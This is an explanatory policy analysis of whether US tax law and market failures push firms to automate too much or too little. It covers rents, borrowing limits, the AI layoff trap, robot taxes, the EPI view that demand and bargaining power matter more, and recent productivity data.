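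Both sides also cite average tax rates, which are a poor guide to how taxes affect automation. Michel reports estimates that investment faces average effective rates between the mid-20s and mid-30s. ITEP finds that 706 large corporations paid 10.4 percent of their American profits in federal income tax in 2025. Average rates include tax on unusually high profits from investments that a firm would have made anyway. Whether a firm automates one more task depends on the marginal rate, the tax rate on an investment that only just breaks even.

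### How strongly savers respond to taxes

The elasticity of capital supply may be the most important number in the paper, and economists' estimates of it differ by a factor of ten or more. Zwick was surprised that the authors set it at 0.65, slightly below their figure for labor, because most economists think capital responds more than labor does. He pointed to House and Shapiro, who estimated elasticities of 6 to 14 from an early round of bonus depreciation. If the elasticity were 6 and R stayed the same, the formula above would give an optimal capital tax of about 4 percent, and the 10 percent rate of the 2010s would have been too high.

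The authors reply that such studies measure how firms rush to buy equipment during a temporary tax break, while the model depends on how much more households save in the long run when they can keep more of the return. Studies of wealth taxes in Europe found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. One of these studies implies long-run values of 0.58 for wealthy households and 1.15 for very wealthy ones, or up to 1.9 if returns on capital are higher. Robert Hall of Stanford still thought any value below 1 was extremely low, and Katz suspected that money moving between countries could push the elasticity above 1.

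By the same formula, the optimal rate would be 10 percent if the elasticity were about 2. The finding that the tax system of the 2010s favored machines therefore holds under moderate changes to the assumed elasticity but not under very large ones. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction, because assuming that capital markets are as imperfect as labor markets cuts the gains in employment and welfare by about half.

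### The 2025 tax law

Under earlier law, firms could immediately deduct only 40 percent of the cost of equipment in 2025, and that share would have fallen to zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored full expensing and extended it to factory buildings. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how the law changed the tax on new corporate investments.

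| Investment | Before the law, 2025 | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

A negative tax rate is a subsidy. Firms that borrow face lower rates than the table suggests, since the rate on corporate equipment is −21.2 percent when firms finance it entirely with debt and 9.3 percent when they finance it with shareholders' money.

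These estimates help settle an argument about the 2020 paper. Michel says the paper's low tax rate on capital comes largely from mishandling the timing of deductions. Zwick had a similar worry, because bonus depreciation reduces a firm's taxes now but raises them later. The Congressional Research Service counts taxes over the whole life of an investment, and its rates for equipment and software are even lower than the paper's. The law also made the 2017 income tax cuts permanent, but workers were already receiving those. The gap between tax rates on labor and machines has therefore probably widened since Acemoglu and his coauthors wrote. By their formula, a 3.3 percent tax on equipment would be optimal only if the elasticity of capital supply were about 7.

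The law may not cause much additional automation, though. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law reduced the overall cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent, which would raise investment by about 1.4 percent. The cost falls much less than the tax rate because the tax applies only to the investor's return, and most of the cost of using equipment is wear and obsolescence.

### AI and the tax code

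Many companies rent AI instead of buying it, and they can deduct the fees as they pay them, like wages. The tax break for equipment goes mainly to the companies that build data centers. It doesn't encourage other firms to automate unless it lowers the fees they pay for AI.

AI may also save more than so-so automation does. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based on estimates discussed by Acemoglu, that AI cuts the cost of each task it takes over by 20 percent. That is well above the 10.15 percent saving at which, under the 2020 paper's rule, a firm could automate. In the earlier example, the machine would cost $80 instead of $98, and society would come out ahead if more than one in five displaced workers found equally valuable work. Some uses of AI will save much less than 20 percent, and the argument that automation is excessive would still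 apply to those.

The government's $25 loss in the example could become a budget problem. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030, but they warn that the gain could be smaller if the growth goes to capital income, which the government taxes less. In a model of the European Union, Bastani and colleagues find that automation could raise output by 12 percent and still increase budget deficits by nearly 1 percent of output if public services grow along with demand for them.

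Several politicians and economists want to tax AI directly. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, has proposed a tax on computing power, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called this a sensible option for slowing automation. But such a tax is closer to a tax on capital than to the automation tax in the 2020 paper, because a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors would pay the same rate as a call center that uses it to replace its staff.

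Recent models differ on whether to tax robots and AI. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), which uses a model fitted to the American economy, finds that the best robot tax is zero under its baseline assumptions. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

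Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would deny full expensing to AI data centers unless they meet a high environmental standard. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed denying full expensing to new data centers and taxing their operators' revenue. The Tax Foundation's *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. Most of the money would come early, because data center owners would still get their deductions, but later. By 2036 the bill would be costing the government $1.1 billion a year.

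## Other reasons firms may automate too much or too little

Even if taxes treated workers and machines equally, a firm could profit from a machine that leaves society worse off, or pass up one that would leave society better off. Economists call these cases market failures. They arise when the prices a firm faces don't reflect all the ways its decision harms or benefits other people.

### Jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere

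Some jobs pay workers more than they could earn in other work. A union may have bargained for high wages, a licensing rule may keep competitors out, or an employer may pay extra so that people work hard and stay. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Firms have a strong reason to automate these jobs because they save the whole wage, including the rent.

If a worker earns $135 in her job and could earn $100 elsewhere, a machine that does the job for $110 saves the firm $25. But once she moves, society has spent $110 to free up work worth $100. The extra $35 she earned, called a rent, distorts the firm's choice in the same way as the tax on labor in the previous section, so neutral taxes wouldn't fix the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when such distortions differ from task to task, firms automate too much even if taxes are optimal.

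Getting rid of overpaid jobs might seem to make the economy more efficient. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue the opposite. An employer who has to pay $135 hires only people who bring in at least $135, so too few people work in such jobs to begin with, and automation pushes more of them into jobs where they produce less. (The argument fails if a union and a firm bargain over the number of jobs as well as the pay, because they can then agree on an efficient number.)

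Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the rents by comparing 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. They used pay differences between industries and occupations, how much people's wages fell after they lost a job, and how rarely people quit. They estimate that automated jobs paid 19 to 45 percent more than the workers' alternatives, with a central figure of 35 percent.

They also assume that machines cut the cost of a task by 30 percent. The middle columns of the table show what that would mean for a worker who could earn $100 elsewhere. The last column gives the paper's estimates for the whole economy, which also account for displaced workers competing with others for jobs.

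| Extra pay in automated jobs | Firm's saving | Fall in worker's output | Gain to society | Effect of automation on total factor productivity, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $36.00 | $20.00 | $16.00 | +1.3% |
| 35% | $40.50 | $35.00 | $5.50 | +0.3% |
| 50% | $45.00 | $50.00 | −$5.00 | −0.5% |

Without this waste, automation would have raised productivity by about 3 percent, so the first two rows imply that the waste offset 60 to 90 percent of the gain. The 20 percent figure may be more reliable because it comes from the wages people lost after losing a job. It compares the same workers' pay before and after, while pay differences between industries may partly reflect skill.

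The assumed saving matters as much as the rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo took their 30 percent saving from research on industrial robots and applied it to all automation, including software, because they lacked data on other machines. If automated jobs pay 35 percent extra, a machine must cut costs by more than about 26 percent for society to gain. The 20 percent saving that Bastani and colleagues assume for AI would be too small, unless AI replaces people in jobs with smaller rents. That is possible, since Acemoglu and Restrepo find some evidence that the waste was greatest early in the period, which is what would happen if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first.

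### Workers who cannot borrow while they retrain

People who lose a job to a machine often earn little for a while and then recover part of their income as they retrain or find other work. Borrowing against their future pay would let them keep up their spending in the meantime, but many can't borrow enough because banks rarely lend much to someone without a job.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that this makes firms automate too fast. A firm uses the market interest rate to compare this year's dollars with future dollars. For a displaced worker who is cutting back on necessities, a dollar this year is worth far more than that rate implies. Slower automation gives such workers more income in the years when they need it most, but the firm has no reason to consider that benefit.

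In their model of the American economy, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its long-run level. The best policy would stretch this to 22 years with a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of a 0.80 percent rise in consumption. Other workers would lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent.

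If the government could get enough money to displaced workers while they retrained, that would be better than the tax, because firms could automate at full speed. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that, to help as much as the tax does, wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 for the average worker whose job is automated. That would cost far more than the United States budgets for its existing program for workers displaced by trade.

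### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Laid-off workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how this can lead competing firms to automate until workers and owners are both worse off.

Each firm in an industry decides how many of its workers to replace with AI, which is cheaper. Displaced workers recover only part of their income, so they spend less. The firms share the industry's sales equally, so a firm that lays someone off keeps the whole cost saving but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, while its rivals bear the rest.

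Suppose five firms each employ 100 people at $50,000 a year, and AI could do each job for $35,000. A displaced worker recovers 20 percent of her old pay and loses $40,000, half of which she would have spent on these firms' products. Each layoff saves the employer $15,000 but reduces the industry's sales by $20,000, or $4,000 per firm. If every job is equally easy to automate, a firm will replace all its workers or none. The table shows how one firm's annual profit changes.

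| | Four rivals keep their workers | Four rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$1.6 million |
| Firm automates | +$1.1 million | −$0.5 million |

Whatever its rivals do, the firm makes $1.1 million more by automating. All five therefore automate, and each ends up $500,000 worse off than if none had. Firms automate even if they foresee this, because a firm that held back while its rivals automated would lose even more. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the full $20,000 loss from each layoff, so in this model competition makes the problem worse.

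The firms could promise one another to automate less, but each would gain $1.1 million by breaking the promise, and rivals can't easily see how much work a firm has automated. An agreement among only some of the firms may not be worth keeping, because three firms acting together would lose $12,000 in sales per layoff but save $15,000.

A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision either. At a rate of 50 percent, the firm would gain $550,000 from automating instead of $1.1 million, so it would still automate. A universal basic income wouldn't change the decision either, because it adds the same amount to sales whether or not the firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favor a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on rivals. In the example, the tax would be $16,000 per job, which would make automation unprofitable.

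Their objection to taxing capital income applies only to a tax on profits after all costs. If firms must deduct the cost of equipment over several years, a higher profit tax makes machines more expensive and does discourage automation.

### How well the layoff model's assumptions hold

The result depends on how much income displaced workers recover. In the example, the five firms lose from automating together only if displaced workers lose more than 60 percent of their pay. The long-run losses in the 2020 tax paper are at most 25 percent. At that level, each layoff would cost the industry only $6,250 in sales, and all five firms would profit from automating. Losses are larger soon after a layoff, so the trap is more plausible as a temporary problem if AI displaces many people at once. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement on the necessary scale has not happened.

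Their basic model also assumes that firm owners spend none of their profits in the industry. When they drop this assumption, the problem shrinks, but it disappears only if owners spend enough of the savings to replace the lost sales. That is impossible in the example, because each layoff saves $15,000 but reduces sales by $20,000.

But the model leaves out what the sellers of AI do with their revenue. In the example, they receive $35,000 for each job. If their employees and owners spent half of it on the five firms' products, as the displaced workers had done with their pay, the firms would get back $17,500 of the lost $20,000. A single industry might get none of that money back, but much of it would return somewhere in the economy unless the sellers saved it or were abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem is worse across many industries because lost spending spreads from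 one to another, but spending by AI companies and their suppliers would spread in the same way.

Another weakness of the model is that cheaper production attracts no extra spending, which rules out much of the productivity effect. An extension lets AI raise output, which lowers prices. If output doubled while total spending dropped by 20 percent, prices would fall by 60 percent, and people as a group could buy twice as much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their welfare measure, which counts dollars, understates such gains, and they don't claim that more productive AI makes society poorer overall.

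The model also has no central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, include one in a model where workers spend all their income and owners save much of theirs. They suppose AI raises the share of income going to capital from 40 to 43 percent and the economy's potential output by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, spending falls, and by their formula output eventually drops about 7 percent. If it instead sets rates to keep everyone employed, output rises toward its new potential, and workers' consumption falls at first but ends up higher than before.

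Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to such a policy. Full employment may at first require lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut dollar wages, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor would help with both by making workers cheaper to hire and giving them more to spend.

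A central bank can replace the lost sales by cutting interest rates as layoffs mount, provided it has room to cut and accepts some inflation. This weakens the claim that only an automation tax can solve the problem. A tax for this purpose makes most sense if displacement is very fast and interest rates are already near zero.

### Why firms may automate too little

The demand argument can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If displaced workers in the five-firm example found jobs that paid 10 percent more than their old ones, each layoff would add $2,500 to the industry's sales. The firm responsible would get only $500 of that, so firms would tend to automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this case less likely because displaced workers have usually suffered lasting losses.

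A better-documented reason is that inventors keep little of the value they create, because competitors copy them and customers get lower prices. William Nordhaus of Yale estimated in 2004 that innovators captured about 2 percent of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that American firms' research benefited society at least twice as much as it benefited the firms.

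Those estimates cover all kinds of innovation, so they support more research in general rather than more automation. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the possibility that work on automation displaces work on inventions that would help workers more. Society could then have too little innovation overall and still devote too much of it to automation. The estimates also concern invention, while rents and borrowing limits affect adoption, so a country could invent too few machines and still install too many of those it has.

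Adoption also has spillovers, because firms learn from one another's mistakes. Suppose a robot would save each of ten similar factories $50,000, but the first factory to install one has to spend $100,000 working out how to use it. That factory would lose $50,000, so none wants to go first, even though the ten together would come out $400,000 ahead. ITIF's proposal to fund demonstrations for small manufacturers responds to this kind of problem.

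Market power can lead firms to automate too little or too much. A firm with little competition can survive with outdated methods, and because it restricts output to keep prices high, it has fewer units on which automation could save money. But an employer that dominates its local labor market may automate too much. To hire one more person, it has to raise pay for everyone, so an extra worker costs it more than that worker's wage.

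Regulations and job protections can also either discourage or encourage automation. A rule that only a licensed person may do a task prevents firms from automating it, and some union contracts, including those at American ports, restrict automation directly. But a license or contract that raises pay without restricting machines creates a rent and gives firms more reason to automate.

### Taxing robots to reduce inequality

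Even if firms were automating efficiently, a government might tax robots to help the workers who lose out. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, model an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive. The government can see how much people earn but not what kind of work they do, so it can't send money only to routine workers. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and everyone else, which makes it easier to redistribute through the income tax.

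The best robot tax in their model is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. It is temporary because people choose an occupation when they are young and can't switch later. Helping older routine workers therefore doesn't affect their choice of career, but generous support for routine work would discourage young people from learning other skills. The government has to commit to the plan, because in later decades it would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was then in routine work.

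Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula for the best tax on robots without modeling production in detail. The formula depends mainly on how much robots change wages at different levels of income, which economists can estimate. In the 2022 draft, they found a best tax of between about 3.8 and 6.4 percent. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports a range of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value in the published version.

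The taxes are small because the income tax can do most of the redistribution, while a robot tax also discourages useful machines. Costinot and Werning add that the best tax may fall as robots improve, even if inequality rises. Their results for trade suggest one reason. Robots and Chinese imports had similar effects on American wages, but imports are a much larger part of the economy, so taxing them does more damage for the same effect on wages. They recommend a tax on trade of about 0.1 percent or less. If robots become a large part of the economy, the same logic would favor a lower tax on them.

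These results assume that people who lose a routine job can still find work at some wage. They also leave out rents and borrowing limits, which could justify a higher tax.

### What economists would need to measure

To measure how much automation wastes because of rents, economists need to know what each machine saves and what the workers it replaces earn afterward. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest linking employment records to data on firms' technology and finances. To judge how much borrowing limits matter, it would help to know how much savings and credit displaced workers have, and how much they cut their spending before their income recovers.

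Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries where many competitors lay people off at once, such as customer support. Falling profits alone would not establish a layoff trap, because competition can also reduce profits by forcing firms to pass their savings on to customers. In a layoff trap, customers would be spending less because they had lost income, so researchers would also have to track household incomes and spending.

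A government could test whether firms automate too little by offering loans or demonstrations to randomly chosen small manufacturers and comparing their costs a few years later with those of similar firms that weren't offered either. Large savings would suggest that a lack of credit or knowledge had kept firms from automating.

Adding up separate estimates of these failures would give the wrong total, because all three arguments for too much automation are based on the same loss of pay. A worker whose pay drops from $135 to $100 has lost a $35 rent, may be unable to borrow, and buys less from other firms.

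## The case that demand and bargaining power matter more than automation

Some economists think the pace of automation has little to do with American workers' troubles. Since 1979, pay for most workers has grown much more slowly than productivity, and unemployment has often stayed high for years. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame Congress for leaving the federal minimum wage unchanged for long periods, failing to protect workers who wanted to form unions, and allowing too much unemployment. They think technology helped, because typical wages might have fallen without the productivity growth it brought.

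Bivens and Zipperer work at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Economists at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), another left-leaning think tank, make a similar case.

### Two models of how employers set pay

In a competitive labor market, supply and demand determine both pay and employment, because a firm loses its workers if it pays less than the going wage and loses money if it pays more. If one group's pay falls, either more of those workers want jobs or employers want fewer of them. Economists can count workers with and without degrees and measure what each group earns, but they can't observe demand directly. When college graduates become more numerous and their relative pay still rises, economists who use this model infer that demand for them has grown, and technology seems the obvious cause.

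Bivens and Zipperer prefer a model in which employers have power over pay. Drawing on the economist Alan Manning, they attribute part of that power to the nuisance of changing jobs. People have to search for openings, rearrange child care and switch health insurance.

Suppose a worker produces $30 an hour for her employer. She could earn $28 elsewhere, but she would accept $4 an hour less to avoid the trouble of moving. Her employer can therefore pay her as little as $24 before she leaves, and as much as $30 before losing money on her. A union or a minimum wage could raise her pay from $24 to $29 without her losing the job. Economists call the span between the two limits a range of indeterminacy, and it could explain why studies often find that a higher minimum wage has no significant effect on employment.

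Suppose a new machine raises her output to $33 an hour. In a competitive market, rival employers with the same machine would bid her pay up to $33. In the second model, she gets part of the gain only if she has the bargaining power to claim it, which depends on unions, labor law and how easily she could find another job.

Bivens and Zipperer go too far when they say that economists who blame technology for wage inequality always assume competitive markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on rents is an exception, since automation in their model lowers pay by eliminating jobs that paid more than the competitive wage. Technology can also change the range of wages open to bargaining. If software could do the worker's job for $27 an hour, her employer would rather replace her than pay more than that. The most she could bargain for would fall from $30 to $27, even if the firm never bought the software.

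### Why unemployment depends on spending

If a hotel has rooms and staff for 50 parties and only 45 turn up, some of the staff have nothing to do. Bivens and Zipperer use this example to explain unemployment, which rises when total spending (aggregate demand) falls short of what the economy could produce with nearly everyone employed (potential output).

Faster automation raises potential output, so in principle it could leave spending short of what the economy can produce. But potential output changes slowly, while spending can collapse within months. In the five recessions that began between 1980 and 2007, GDP growth dropped by an average of 4.6 percentage points from the year before. Growth in potential output also slowed, by 0.4 points, whereas a burst of labor-saving technology would have sped it up.

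This is good evidence that automation didn't set off those recessions, but it can't rule out slower damage. In these estimates, potential output is what the economy can produce without inflation rising. If automation left more people unable to find suitable work, economists could record the result as lower potential output rather than weak demand.

Over longer periods, fast productivity growth has coincided with low unemployment. In the business cycle that began in 1948, productivity grew by 4.1 percent a year and unemployment averaged 4.2 percent. In the cycle that began in 1973, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and unemployment averaged 6.7 percent. Across all twelve cycles since the Second World War, the correlation between productivity growth and unemployment is about −0.7. Low unemployment may have caused some of the productivity growth, since firms have more reason to buy labor-saving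 machines when workers are scarce.

Bivens and Zipperer also cite research by David Autor and Anna Salomons, which found that when productivity in one industry rises by 1 percent, employment in that industry falls by about 0.1 percent. But people spend the extra income elsewhere, which creates nearly as many jobs as the industry lost, and industries that buy its cheaper product add almost twice as many jobs as it lost.

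### The late 1990s

The Economic Policy Institute's best evidence comes from the years when the internet spread through the economy. *Robots, or automation, are not the problem* puts productivity growth at 3.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2002, up from 1.5 percent between 1973 and 1995. If faster technological change caused unemployment, the unemployment rate should have risen, but it fell from 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4.0 percent in 2000. Most workers' wages also grew at a healthy pace for the first time in decades, according to Bivens and Zipperer.

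Bivens and Zipperer also point out that Americans worried about personal computers in the early 1980s, the offshoring of office work in the early 2000s, robots and self-driving cars in the 2010s, and AI now. They found no serious wave of alarm in the mid- to late 1990s, when technology was changing the economy fastest, and they attribute this to plentiful jobs. There was some alarm in that period, as Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work* predicted mass technological unemployment.

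The technology boom itself created much of the demand in the late 1990s. Companies spent heavily on building the internet, and people whose shares had soared also spent more. Notes from a webinar by the Economic Policy Institute (2026) describe both the stock bubble and the investment as much bigger than those in today's AI boom. We therefore can't tell from this period whether ordinary monetary and fiscal policy could produce the same result without a bubble. The gains were also unequal, since by Bivens and Zipperer's own estimates, college graduates' pay advantage over other workers grew from about 58 percent in 1995 to 63 percent in 2000.

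It is also only one episode. Low unemployment raised pay at the bottom again in the late 2010s, when real wages near the bottom grew by 2.8 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent at the median (Bernstein and Baker 2019). Pay gaps narrowed again between 2021 and 2023. But productivity was growing slowly in the late 2010s, so that period can't show whether tight labor markets protect workers from rapid automation.

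The decades after the Second World War are a better test, with fast productivity growth, low unemployment and rising pay. That record fits two explanations. EPI can credit strong unions, while *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoğlu and Johnson, 2023) argues that automation and the creation of new tasks used to be roughly in balance.

### Technology as an alibi

Bivens and Zipperer think that blaming technology excuses the people who chose the policies that hurt workers. Unlike the introduction of a new computer chip, the minimum wage is decided by a vote in Congress.

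Bivens and Zipperer give an example from the mid-2010s, when many people had been out of work for more than six months. Employers had so many applications that they used software to sort them, and many programmed it to reject anyone who hadn't worked in the previous six months. Bivens and Zipperer argue that banning this practice, as some people proposed, would only have changed who got the jobs. If 100 people apply for 10 openings, 90 won't be hired for them whatever the software does. Employers might also have switched to another shortcut, such as demanding degrees for jobs that didn't need them.

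More spending would have created more job openings. As unemployment fell in the late 2010s, long-term unemployment fell even faster, which supports the view that weak demand was causing it.

The argument is weaker as a case against the ban. Someone who has been jobless for a year may need the next opening more than someone who lost a job last week, so it can matter who gets hired even when the number of jobs is fixed. Congress could also have both banned the practice and raised spending. Bivens and Zipperer reply that policymakers have limited attention, and that addressing each new technology leaves them less time for the shortage of jobs.

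### What EPI and CEPR recommend for AI

EPI's recommendations for AI are policies it would support anyway. It wants the government to keep unemployment low, remove obstacles to forming unions, and improve unemployment, health and retirement benefits so that losing a job does less harm. Bernstein and Baker also recommend higher minimum wages. Bivens and Zipperer cite the pandemic relief laws of December 2020 and March 2021 as evidence that policy can restore jobs quickly. Unemployment fell from 6.7 percent to below 4 percent within a year. Inflation also surged, and economists still argue about how much of it the spending caused.

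The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) objects to AI-specific rules because employers can switch tools. Its *Federal AI legislation* compares the problem to the drafting of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1930s law on wages and hours. Congress considered listing the arrangements employers might use to avoid the law, such as piece work, but chose a broad definition of employment instead. Similarly, EPI would rather protect workers from unsafe quotas or intrusive surveillance in general than regulate the software that currently imposes them.

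The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) does support some rules for AI. In April 2026 it helped lead *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, a letter asking for minimum federal protections that states could exceed. The webinar notes also list a "token tax" to slow demand for AI, which is odd given EPI's view that the pace of technology isn't the problem.

Dean Baker, a co-founder of CEPR, would respond to an AI productivity boom by shortening the workweek. In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, he suggests requiring overtime pay after 34 or 36 hours instead of 40 and raising the overtime premium from 50 to 75 percent. He says that, as a crude approximation, 20 percent fewer hours per worker would mean 20 percent more jobs. The increase would be 25 percent if total hours stayed the same, but they might fall, because firms facing higher overtime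 costs could also produce less or automate more.

Bivens and Zipperer wrote in 2024 that "it's possible" AI could be the technology that finally makes most workers worse off, but they saw no evidence of it yet. In May 2026 they still described their level of alarm as "pretty low". If AI does have that effect, they would favor redistributing ownership of AI and the businesses that profit from it, because higher wages can't do much for people whose labor has lost its value.

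For now, EPI thinks a collapse of the AI boom could also threaten jobs. According to the webinar notes, AI-related spending accounted for about half of American growth in 2025, including purchases by people whose shares had gained value. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens recommends the standard response to a recession if that spending reverses.

### What strong demand cannot repair

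A laid-off worker may find a new job quickly and still never earn as much again. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow men who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the long run, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses come to $70,000 and $140,000. Strong demand greatly reduces the loss from a layoff, but the remaining loss is still large.

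One reason is that a worker's skills can lose their value. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how skill requirements changed in each occupation. They estimate that technological change explains 45 percent of the drop in earnings after job loss. New openings in workers' old occupations often require skills they lack, so they move to lower-paying occupations that still use the skills they have. More spending can't give workers the skills they lack, such as the software skills that architects now expect of draftsmen.

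Bivens and Zipperer agree that some workers, especially older ones, may never find a job as good as the one they lost. They attribute much of the harm to the scarcity of union jobs and the loss of benefits tied to a job. But *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, by Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, finds that for workers displaced in the Great Recession, losing an unusually high-paying employer explains little of the loss in earnings. Better health insurance and unemployment benefits would still help these workers, but making high-paying employers more common might not restore much of their pay.

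Demand policy may also run into inflation. Baker argues that an AI boom would make this unlikely, because inflation roughly equals wage growth minus productivity growth. If productivity grew by 5 percent a year, wages could grow by 7 percent with inflation at only 2 percent. That calculation assumes a constant labor share. The full version is:

inflation ≈ wage growth − productivity growth − growth in the labor share

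If automation shrank the labor share by 2 percent a year, the same wage growth would bring 4 percent inflation. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, keeping everyone employed may at first require prices to rise, and rapid productivity growth can coincide with a weak job market and high inflation.

### Technology as a source of bargaining power

EPI treats bargaining power as the cause of low pay and technology as a tool that employers or workers could use, but technology can also determine which of them has the power.

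Bivens and Zipperer describe how this could happen, using a model by the economist Samuel Bowles. An employer can get people to work hard by paying them well, so that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Suppose a firm could hire people for $24 an hour but pays $28 to keep them working hard. Supervisors would cost $6 per hour of work, which is more than the extra $4 in pay. Then monitoring software becomes available for $1 an hour, so the firm cuts pay to $24 and saves $3. Workers lose $4 and output doesn't change, so society is $1 an hour poorer even though profits have risen.

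Employers first installed electronic recorders in trucks to check that drivers were resting enough, and now use them to avoid paying for time when cargo isn't moving. Bivens and Zipperer respond that drivers could use the same recorders to prove how long they wait unpaid at ports, and that the Teamsters union of the 1950s would probably have refused the recorders. That is a good reason to think unions matter, but the recorders still helped employers once the union was weak.

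Employers can also use technology to keep unions out. EPI's report on federal legislation describes a complaint by an Amazon worker in Kentucky that the company used missed productivity targets as a pretext to punish him for leading a union campaign. In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) argue that the AI industry's plans depend on displacing workers while increasing the industry's own power. If they are right, unions will be harder to rebuild after AI has spread through workplaces, and some AI-specific rules may be needed first.

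Unions already negotiate rules on how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America's contract with film and television producers lets writers use AI but stops studios from using it to deny writers credit. Bivens and Zipperer present the contract as proof of what bargaining power can achieve.

### Common ground with the other two positions

EPI and CEPR agree with Furman and ITIF that productivity has grown too slowly and that faster growth would be welcome. EPI uses Atkinson and Wu's figures on occupational churn to argue that technology hasn't been unusually disruptive. If Bivens and Zipperer are right that long periods of weak demand discourage investment in labor-saving technology, full employment would also lead firms to automate more.

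Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) agree with Acemoglu that firms can profit from technology that does little for productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson also make the same criticism of surveillance software as EPI does. But Acemoglu wants to change the technology as well as the balance of power. In a 2026 paper for The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose nine ways for public policy to encourage AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. Bivens and Zipperer doubt that national policymakers should try to micromanage how workplaces use AI.

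EPI's recommendations for higher minimum wages and stronger unions would make labor more expensive, which would give firms more reason to automate, even though that isn't their purpose. EPI would therefore need strong demand to create good jobs for the people its policies helped to displace.

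## How fast the United States has been automating

No statistical agency counts the tasks that machines take over each year, so economists infer the pace of automation from output per hour, the mix of occupations and the number of robots. Output per hour and the mix of occupations suggest that automation was slow for much of the past 50 years. The United States ranks among the world's top ten countries in robot counts. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a fourth method, based on labor's share of each industry's income, and found that displacement sped up after 1987.

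### Productivity growth

Gordon estimates that growth in American output per hour slowed from about 2.8 percent a year in the middle of the twentieth century to 1.8 percent in the decades that followed and 1.1 percent by the 2010s. Growth has since recovered. The table shows growth rates for nonfarm businesses from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
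|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

The comparison with Gordon's figures is rough because productivity usually grows more slowly in the whole economy than in business alone. Still, the recent pace is close to the average since 1947, so it doesn't support claims that automation has stalled or that machines are replacing people at an unprecedented rate.

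Figures for a single year are less reliable. BLS raised its first estimate of productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, by 0.3 percentage points. It raised its estimate of annualized growth for the third quarter alone from 3.6 to 4.9 percent.

AI accounts for little of the recovery so far, as Carollo and colleagues found. Furman estimates that AI has contributed half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. Growth since 2019 has been 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, so AI would explain about a tenth of the improvement.

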